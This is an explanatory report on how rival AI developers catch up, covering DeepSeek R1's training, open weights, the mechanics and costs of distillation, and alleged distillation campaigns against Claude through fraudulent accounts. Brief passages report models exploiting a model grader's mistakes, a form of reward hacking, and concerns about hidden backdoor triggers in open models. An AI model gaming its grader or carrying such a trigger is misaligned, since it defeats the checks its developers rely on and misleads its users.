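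Small model size probably helps explain DeepSeek's early failures. Guo and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion weights, which didn't improve meaningfully on the AIME. It began to work when they moved to models with 32 billion weights or more. A team that tested only small models could easily have concluded that the idea was wrong, but after September 2024 it would have known that somebody had made it work.

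DeepSeek also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer. Steps were hard to define and hard to check, and when a model did the checking, the model being trained could exploit the checker's mistakes. OpenAI had published an influential paper on judging individual steps in 2023, and its first author, Hunter Lightman, later worked on o1. A follower looking for clues in OpenAI's published research could therefore have lost time on a method that DeepSeek couldn't get to work at scale. DeepSeek had the same problem with tree search, which was the popular guess about OpenAI's method after the press reports on Q*.

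Training that rewarded correct final answers raised the AIME score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added further rounds of training for the finished R1. In the company's own comparison on the same test, R1 scored 79.8 per cent and o1 scored 79.2.

The final training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took about 278 hours on 512 chips, or less than 12 of the 130 days. DeepSeek puts the cost at $294,000, which excludes the starting model and earlier experiments. Most of the delay must have gone into other work, such as finding the method and preparing a good enough starting model.

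R1's release spared other developers much of that search by giving them the algorithm, the form of the rewards, an account of what had failed, weights to run and complete traces to read. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley reported reproducing the basic effect in a model with three billion weights, for less than $30, on a number game simple enough for a small model. DeepSeek had not released its training data or code, so the model-hosting company Hugging Face started a public project to rebuild them.

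### The near-copy of AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is a better test of how much a follower can do without the leader's outputs, because rivals initially had no model to query. DeepMind showed its results on 30 November 2020 at CASP14, a contest in predicting protein shapes. David Baker's lab at the University of Washington then built RoseTTAFold, knowing the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its details or the training methods. The lab published its work on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's full paper.

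Ho, reading figures off a chart, puts RoseTTAFold at about 80 per cent on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, and AlphaFold 2 at about 90. He estimates that RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much training compute. Baker's group had worked on protein structure for more than two decades, which fits Levin and colleagues' finding that a firm's own research is the best way to learn what a rival has done.

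R1 came closer to its target in less time, probably in part because its method turned out to be simple, while much of AlphaFold 2's performance depended on details DeepMind had not yet published. DeepSeek could also use o1 itself, at least to compare answers. With only two cases, it's hard to say how much each difference mattered.

### Whether the followers were already close

The followers may have been working on reasoning models anyway. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with the kind of learning used in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. DeepSeek published the algorithm behind R1 seven months before o1 appeared. Ho has also heard, by word of mouth, that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic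 must already have had most of the necessary software and expertise. Release dates would then greatly overstate how long copying took, because Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025.

In another DeepSeek experiment, Guo and colleagues applied their method to a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024. The resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's finished version. It is unclear from the paper whether the team ran the test before o1 came out or merely chose a model from before then. Either way, the starting model could not have picked up o1's answers from the web, so the method doesn't depend on them.

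No comparable model came out before o1, and four followed within 130 days. This timing seems to favour copying, but it would also fit several companies having obtained good enough starting models at about the same time. DeepSeek's failures with small models make the second explanation plausible.

The release of o1 most likely changed the followers' priorities more than their ideas. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, and the model's accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer. A team that hadn't seen OpenAI's charts would have had less reason to keep training that long.

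### Open weights

Access to the weights reveals much more than access to an API, because the files that come with them describe the model's design precisely enough for other people to run it. Raschka used the released configuration of Inkling, the first model from Thinking Machines Lab, to check how it processes text before the main network. Thinking Machines Lab, whose founder came from OpenAI, says that Inkling's mixture-of-experts design "largely follows DeepSeek-V3", the public work of a Chinese competitor.

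Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling's weights with little information about the training data. Its *Training Data Documentation* lists broad categories, such as public web content and data from third parties, but names no datasets. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* argues that a buyer can't rule out hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off. Sequoia invests in American AI companies, so it has an interest in the argument, but it doesn't claim that any Chinese model contains such a trigger.

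A developer can also adapt an open model instead of training its own. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 1 per cent of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69 per cent in February 2026, according to figures Sequoia cites from the ATOM Project, which promotes American open models. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* reports that Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen and that 8090, an American software company, moved much of its work to Moonshot's Kimi K2 because it was cheaper and performed better. Other organisations told the newsletter that they couldn't use Chinese models because of their compliance rules or the effect on their brand.

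Chinese developers had earlier built on American models. Mint describes Alibaba's early Qwen models as an undistinguished offshoot of Meta's Llama. DeepSeek trained versions of Llama and Qwen on 800,000 examples generated with R1, then released the resulting models for anyone to use.

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling in July 2026 after training it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. The lab started post-training with examples generated by open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This step used a small fraction of the compute, and most of the rest went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million practice attempts.

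A small share of the compute can still matter a lot. As the DeepSeek calculation shows, a model that almost never succeeds learns very little from its attempts, but good examples can raise its success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work. Thinking Machines Lab hasn't published a version trained without Kimi's examples, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they helped.

Inkling was more than a copy of Kimi K2.5. In the company's own figures, the two are almost level on a test of difficult academic questions, at 29.7 and 29.4 per cent. On a test of work in a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8 per cent, ahead of Kimi K2.5 at 51.3 but far behind GLM-5.2 at 82.7. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is focusing on letting customers adapt its models rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic. Willison thinks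 Inkling looks competitive with Chinese open-weight models and welcomes it as a new American option.

OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' outputs in this way, so Sequoia argues that Chinese open models give Western developers a teacher model they can legally use, which they can't get at home. Sequoia also cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, although they haven't announced a policy. If they did restrict access, Western companies could keep running the weights they already had but would get no newer ones.

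### Publishing less

Leading developers now reveal less about their methods than OpenAI did in its GPT-3 paper. In its GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

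Researchers at Stanford and other universities grade major developers out of 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed both the questions and the set of companies, so the fall overstates the change in any one company's behaviour. The index also covers much besides training methods.

Some developers that used to publish weights have also become more selective. Alibaba keeps its best models closed while releasing many others. Ho noted in April 2026 that Meta was backing away from the open approach Zuckerberg had defended in 2024, though it planned to eventually offer open versions of its new models.

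When leaders publish less, followers can still see that a result is possible, where it helps and what customers pay for it. They lose the settings, data choices and reports of failed experiments that would save them months of testing. Smaller developers probably lose most, because they can't afford to repeat many failed experiments. Even a temporary delay matters when followers are only months behind. If a paper is held back for six months, some of them may match the model it describes before they can read it.

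## Training on a rival model's outputs

A leading developer can stop publishing its methods, but it still has to send answers to its customers, and a competitor can train a model on them. In this technique, called distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Developers routinely distil their own models because a small student is cheaper to run. How much a student can learn from a rival's model depends on how much of that model's output the competitor can see.

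### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The method, known as distillation, got its name from a project to shrink models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted a small model that could do the work of a much larger one, or of a group of them. They pointed out that a trained model gives some probability to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Given a photograph of a BMW, a model might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but many times more than it gives "carrot". A small model trained on these probabilities can learn which mistakes are more reasonable, which it can't learn from the correct label alone.

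A language model does the same with the next token. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j ÷ T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities, so unlikely tokens have more effect on training.

Suppose only three words could follow "The capital of Australia is". The last two columns show how strongly one training example pushes the student's score for each word up or down. At T = 1, the push is the target probability minus the student's probability. If the student is trained only on the word the teacher produced, the target is 1 for that word and 0 for the others.

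| Word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from the probabilities | Push from the word "Canberra" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Sydney | 0.09 | 0.20 | −0.11 | −0.20 |
| banana | 0.01 | 0.20 | −0.19 | −0.20 |

From the word alone, the student learns that Sydney and banana are equally wrong. From the probabilities, it learns that banana is much worse.

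Training works by reducing a number called the loss. Here the loss measures how far the student's probabilities, q, are from the teacher's, p:

D = Σ p_i ln(p_i ÷ q_i)

In the example, D is 0.90 ln(0.90 ÷ 0.60) + 0.09 ln(0.09 ÷ 0.20) + 0.01 ln(0.01 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.26. It would be zero if the two sets of probabilities matched. (Hinton and colleagues use cross-entropy, which differs from D only by an amount the student can't change.)

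They also found that it helps to add a smaller term for the correct answer, where someone knows it. *KDExplainer* (2021) writes the sum as a formula, and with a correction that Hinton and colleagues recommend, T², it becomes

loss = α × (−ln q_correct) + (1 − α) × T² × D

where α is the weight on the correct answer and D uses probabilities at temperature T. The correction is there because the pushes from the teacher's probabilities get weaker as the temperature rises. With α at 0.1 and T at 1, the loss in the example is 0.1 × 0.51 + 0.9 × 0.26, or about 0.29. At T = 2, the teacher's probabilities would be about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the student would pay more attention to the difference between Sydney and banana.

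Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller network made only 74 when it also learned from the large one's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the threes in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

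### Learning from text alone

An API normally returns text without the token probabilities behind it. Some APIs have returned probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, but matching the teacher properly requires the probabilities for every token. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, therefore says in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original method is impossible through an API. He thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what followers do.

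They use ordinary training. The student reads a question and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, with the loss

loss = −(1 ÷ n) × Σ ln q(y_t | question, y_1 … y_(t−1))

where y_t is token number t in an answer of n tokens. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning.

Text still reflects the teacher's probabilities, but with a lot of noise. If the teacher in the example completed the sentence 1,000 times, it would write "Canberra" about 900 times, "Sydney" about 90 and "banana" about ten. The pushes would average out to those in the table's probability column. But a follower can't buy a thousand versions of every sentence, so it needs more examples than it would if it could see the probabilities.

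DeepSeek used this simpler form for the students it trained on R1's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* describes fine-tuning them on text, which an outsider with no access to R1's weights could also have done, although Epoch AI describes them as having learned from the full probabilities. DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 attempt each problem several times and kept only the correct attempts. It also threw out traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. That left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which it added about 200,000 on subjects such as writing and translation. DeepSeek trained the students on the whole set two or three times, without reinforcement learning.

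### When the student writes and the teacher marks

A student model that learns only from a teacher model's text gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. If it has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step, it has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one over a hundred steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). After that mistake, it is continuing a text that the teacher would probably never have written.

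In a newer form, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities serve to mark every token of it:

score = ln p − ln q

In the example, the student scores +0.41 for writing "Canberra", −0.80 for "Sydney" and −3.00 for "banana". Training makes tokens with high scores more likely. The student gets a score for each token, whereas reinforcement learning on final answers gives one score for a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens.

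A follower needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's text to calculate these scores, so the teacher usually has to be an open-weight model or one of the follower's own. Customers of a closed model can still ask it to grade or rewrite the student's attempt. The grade can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in this way, though the number of exchanges was small.

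A student can exploit this kind of grader too. When DeepSeek used one of its own models to judge how helpful answers were, the grades kept rising while the student got worse at programming contests. The company then used such grades only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning.

### Why the working is worth more than the answer

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it contains at most about ten bits of information, as much as ten coin tosses. DeepSeek's mathematics examples averaged 6,094 tokens, and the student model trains on predicting nearly all of them. In one published example, the model finishes a derivation, writes that the result looks too simple, and rechecks its steps before continuing. A student trained only on the answer, 12, would not learn how to derive or check it.

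Student models also learn how long to keep working. On 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem and solved 61.8 per cent, while GPT-4o wrote 711 and solved 24.7 per cent. But writing more isn't enough by itself. Taking the most common answer from 64 separate GPT-4o attempts raised its score on the AIME, a mathematics contest, only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent, probably because no attempt could build on another.

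Some evidence suggests that the reasoning in a training example matters more than whether its final answer is right. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a set of reasoning traces for training. None of the many methods they tried for removing doubtful answers gave a significant improvement over keeping everything.

This explains why leading developers hide their models' reasoning traces. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that examples without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. He also thinks Google stopped showing Gemini's traces because it feared distillation.

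### The students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained six student models on the same examples, so its results show how much a model's size limits what it can learn. These are the company's own figures, in per cent. GPQA tests graduate-level science, and MATH-500 has easier mathematics problems than the AIME.

| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
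| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | not disclosed | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student reached 91 per cent of R1's score on AIME and 87 per cent on GPQA. The smallest student reached 86 per cent of R1's score on the easier mathematics test but only 36 per cent on AIME, though it still beat GPT-4o on both. On GPQA it scored 33.8 per cent, much worse than GPT-4o and not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The two smallest Qwen students started from models that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, which helped their mathematics scores.

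The 32-billion-parameter student needs nearly as much computing per token as R1, a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The student's main advantage is that it needs about a twentieth of the memory.

DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0 per cent on the AIME, against 72.6 for the student, and 55.0 on GPQA, against 62.1. At this size, training on a strong teacher's outputs worked much better than reinforcement learning alone, and DeepSeek says it also took far less computing power. But the teacher had gained much of its own ability through reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek thinks that surpassing existing models will still take larger models and more reinforcement learning.

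### Open recipes

Outsiders can check more of this work when the developer publishes its data. Guha and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 1.2 million examples and compared it with DeepSeek's student model of the same size. Their model scored 53 per cent on the 2025 AIME and 54 per cent on GPQA, while DeepSeek's scored 38 and 33 per cent.

The GPQA gain may be smaller than it looks. The student model scored 33.2 per cent in Guha and colleagues' test, but DeepSeek reported 49.1 per cent for the same model. Measured against DeepSeek's figure, the improvement is about five points rather than about 20. Different test settings could explain the discrepancy, which is a reason not to compare distillation results from different laboratories too closely.

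Their earlier models show how much the choice of examples matters. The previous version learned from about a million examples and scored 38.7 per cent on the 2025 AIME, while the new one learned from about a fifth more and scored nearly 15 points higher. The changes that helped included using only the one or two best sources of questions, choosing harder questions and having the teacher answer each one 16 times.

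Changing the teacher also helped. Students that learned from Alibaba's QwQ-32B did better on average than those that learned from R1, even though R1 beat QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. Students taught programming by a poorly matched teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged 0.5 on the coding tests, compared with 29.5 for those taught by QwQ-32B. A developer trying to catch up therefore won't necessarily get the best student by buying answers from the best model available.

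*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, describes a full training process that included distillation. The institute's 32-billion-weight reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI says Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size, but the paper's summary says only that it was narrowing the gap.

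Anson Ho of Epoch AI bases his estimate of a severalfold saving in compute on results like these. Models distilled from R1 suggest a saving of several times on GPQA but a hundredfold or more on MATH. Ho distrusts the larger number because it depends so much on the test, so he looks for models that keep around 95 per cent of their performance across many tests. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so a sixth of the tokens at the same size means a sixth of the compute. Ho treats Olmo 3's saving as an upper limit because distillation was only part of the process. He also cites a comparison in which people preferred GPT-5's answers to those of the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. This evidence doesn't seem to support an estimate much more precise than "severalfold".

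### What it costs

DeepSeek's 804,745 examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, or roughly 4 billion tokens in total. A follower buying that many at $20 per million would pay $80,000. DeepSeek's own cost was lower, $10,000 by its account, because it ran the teacher model on its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost $2 million at $20 per million. A follower that discards half the answers as wrong pays twice as much for each one it keeps.

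These figures leave out the compute needed to train the student. By the same 6ND formula, training a model with 32 billion weights on 4.3 billion tokens three times takes about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs a few thousand dollars. But four of the six R1 students came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which were trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. Training the 32-billion version on that many tokens takes roughly 1,400 times as much compute as the fine-tuning. Distillation is therefore cheap only for a developer that already has a good base model or can download one.

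Lambert says a follower couldn't afford to use the strongest closed models as graders throughout reinforcement learning. Cost is a serious obstacle for long tasks but not for short mathematics problems. R1-Zero's training involved about 5.3 million attempts. If each was 10,000 tokens long and the grader cost $5 per million tokens read, reading them all would cost about $270,000, which a large company could afford. At the same price, reading 30 million attempts at long tasks, each 100,000 tokens long, would cost $15 million.

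### What imitation missed in 2023

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT made distillation look much less useful. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online. About 70 paid raters, who did not know which model had produced each answer, judged roughly 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

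On standard tests, however, the imitators were no better than their base models at factual questions, programming or general knowledge, and some got worse with more training. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, an imitator used the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its answer was completely wrong. Raters without specialist knowledge could easily miss such errors.

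Copying a narrow skill worked much better. After training on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of one factual test, the models approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Using a larger base model helped more than adding imitation data, and Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should focus on building better base models.

R1's students later made large gains on difficult mathematics and science problems, unlike the earlier imitators in the 2023 tests. Their training text contained a method that a student could reuse on new problems, whereas a ChatGPT conversation usually gave only a polished answer. They also had nearly 30 times as much training text as the earlier imitators, and much stronger base models. Quantity can't fully explain the gains, since Guha and colleagues got good results from 31,600 examples in their smaller experiments. But reasoning traces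 also need a base model that can make use of them, so it is hard to say how much the traces contributed on their own.

The old result still seems to hold for factual knowledge. A model can learn to check its work from traces, but they don't contain every fact it lacks. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge, Guha and colleagues' student model scored 10.2 per cent, while DeepSeek's older student model scored 12.4 per cent.

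### What a student doesn't get

A small student model loses breadth even if it does well on mathematics. Ho notes that OpenAI's "mini" models are often worse at recalling facts, and he would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of skills. This matters less if the student is as large as the teacher, but a student that size costs much more to train and run.

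The student also gains most in the subjects its training examples cover. When Guha and colleagues trained on mathematics traces from QwQ-32B, the student averaged 71.6 on mathematics tests but only 10.9 on programming. With programming traces from the same teacher, it averaged 58.7 on mathematics and 29.5 on programming. A follower can choose training questions to suit the benchmarks buyers look at, which may make the student seem closer to the teacher than it is in everyday use.

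The follower also has to do its own reinforcement learning. The model has to be trained on its own attempts, and generating them takes up most of the compute in this stage. Lambert points out that another model's attempts can't replace them. The follower also needs tasks, software to check the results and engineers who can keep the training stable.

R1's development combined learning from examples with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first trained its base model on a few thousand cleaned-up traces from R1-Zero, raising the model's AIME score from 15.6 per cent to 59.0. A round of reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.0. The traces gave the larger gain, but DeepSeek had to train R1-Zero to get them. A follower with access to a rival's traces could have skipped much of that earlier work, but not the reinforcement learning that came afterwards.

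### How much of the catching up it explains

Some people think distillation is the main reason followers keep up, and that Chinese progress would slow sharply without access to American models. Anthropic makes the related claim that rivals can use distillation to acquire powerful capabilities at a fraction of the usual time and cost. It has an interest in saying so, since it sells the models in question and competes with the companies it accuses.

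The best evidence for this view is DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion weights, in which a model gained far more from training on a teacher model's outputs than from practice alone. IFP's estimate that distillation recovers about half of the 13-month American lead from compute also supports it. Followers may benefit from rivals' outputs even unintentionally. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include OpenAI's outputs in the first stage of V3's training, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

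Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, who blogs as beren, thinks people have oversold distillation. He says developers use a rival's outputs mainly to give a model a start on a new kind of problem, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. If Chinese developers lost access to American models, they could hire Chinese experts to write examples, much as American developers pay companies such as Mercor. They could also have their own models attempt problems many times and train on the successes. Both would cost more than distillation.

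Millidge's main evidence is R1-Zero, which learned to reason without anyone giving it reasoning traces to copy. This evidence is a little weaker because R1-Zero's base model was trained on web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, which may have helped it get started. Millidge also says that Zyphra distils from other models, so he has experience with the practice but also a reason to defend it.

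Lambert's position is closer to the middle. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together took 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, and thinks that much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set was only 20 billion tokens. But he doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese developers or that anyone could easily measure its effect on their lag. In his later post, he expects distillation to be most useful in subjects where a follower is far behind, such as the research-level physics tested by the CritPt benchmark. Elsewhere, he thinks its share of the gains is falling as developers do more reinforcement learning, though he gives no figures.

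OpenThoughts also supports his view that a follower may not need the newest closed model. If the strongest model is often not the best teacher, an open-weight one may be enough. A student model can also overtake its teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely, he believes, because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus.

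The time distillation saves a follower depends on how much compute it saves. IFP's estimate corresponds to a fourfold saving in compute, but by the same lag formula a twofold saving would gain the follower only about three months. Ho's evidence can't distinguish between the two. A better test would put one large base model through the same reinforcement learning twice, with and without a rival's traces, and measure how much extra compute the version without them needed to catch up. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a model near the frontier. DeepSeek's results with smaller models suggest that the traces would save a lot of compute early on, but they don't show how much of that advantage would remain after months of reinforcement learning.

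## Distillation campaigns and the defences against them

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of unauthorised distillation in January 2025, around the time R1 made headlines. It said DeepSeek may have used its data to train a rival model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Such a claim is hard to prove from the finished model, because OpenAI answers on the web pages DeepSeek collected would leave much the same traces as answers DeepSeek gathered on purpose. A year later, Anthropic tried using the traffic on its own servers as evidence instead.

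### The campaigns against Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. (An exchange is a request and the model's answer.) It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

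Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same users. The data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If accurate, these details are good evidence of who sent the requests, but weaker evidence of how much the answers improved anyone's model.

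In a letter to two US senators on 10 June, Anthropic said Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The numbers were much larger by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five. The daily averages below are calculated from those counts.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
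|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of it. The companies' totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to how active each company was. DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests a day as Moonshot, at least for two weeks.

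Alibaba's traffic seems to have grown after the June letter. Even if the later count includes all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter, about 122 million remain for the eight weeks after 5 June, or 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Either Alibaba sped up or Anthropic later found accounts it had missed, in which case it may still be missing some. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

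Nobody outside Anthropic has checked these counts, and Anthropic competes with every company on the list. The counts also mix different activities. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering, such as building reinforcement-learning environments, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. A one-word grade and a long programming session each count as one exchange.

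### Forwarded requests and second-hand transcripts

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. The developers would have kept examples of Claude doing work that people actually want done, and such tasks are hard to invent.

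Forwarding also exposed customers' secrets to an American company. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords while he thought he was using Kimi. Xiaomi allegedly used its own models to answer customers, then ran the saved conversations through Claude to make training data.

A follower can also buy transcripts. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, got some from vendors who had collected them from services that give people access to Claude and record what they type. It also says MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If there is a market in transcripts, a developer can collect a lot of Claude's output without sending Anthropic a single request.

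### Chinese documents and replies

In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The researchers described their own methods, so this evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

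These projects were small, and their authors published them openly. They make it more believable that Alibaba would train on Claude's answers, since it had already trained on OpenAI's, but they are not evidence of fake accounts or of 151 million exchanges.

US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The same official thinks distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it is only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese government policy encourages distillation for use in factories but includes no instruction to distil American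 models. Some developers have asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

Kevin Xu, an investor who visited several of the accused companies, thinks the motive is a shortage of data. He writes in Interconnected that China has no proper equivalent of Scale AI or Mercor, so independent developers such as Moonshot use distillation as a shortcut. He argues that developers inside large technology companies need it less because they can use data from the rest of the business. Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba and Xiaomi are evidence against this, though ByteDance and Tencent, which also have plenty of data, aren't on its list.

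### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it might rival the best American systems. Six days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He also said Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between ways of reaching American models, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. Researchers objected that the officials had not backed up their claims.

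The dates make the claim difficult, though not impossible. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, according to The Next Web (2026). *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted the model two days after Anthropic's letter of 10 June, and that Anthropic then disabled it worldwide. Public access returned on 1 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic X post by Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS."

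Xian left out the few days of access in June. Nobody could train K3 from scratch in 15 days, but a developer can add a rival's outputs late in training. At its average rate for May to July, Moonshot would have needed just over three days to collect as many examples as DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. Fine-tuning on them could have taken less than two weeks, as R1's final training runs did. Fable could therefore have supplied examples late in K3's training, but it is unlikely to be the source of most of K3's ability.

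Users also posted screenshots of K3 calling itself Claude. A model learns its name from its training text, so K3 was probably trained on text in which an assistant used that name. That text could have been collected through fake accounts, bought as transcripts or taken from ordinary web pages, and the name alone doesn't show which version of Claude wrote it. If Moonshot was forwarding requests to Claude at the time, as Anthropic later alleged, some of the screenshots might show Claude's own replies. Testers can avoid that problem by running the downloaded weights on their own machines.

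Colville reports in *Moonshot, Revisited* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested K3 and concluded that it had learned from an older Claude model but not from Fable 5. His conclusion fits Anthropic's February accusation against Moonshot. But it is easier to detect training on an older model's answers than to rule out training on a newer one's, because a small set of Fable 5's answers might leave little trace among millions from earlier models.

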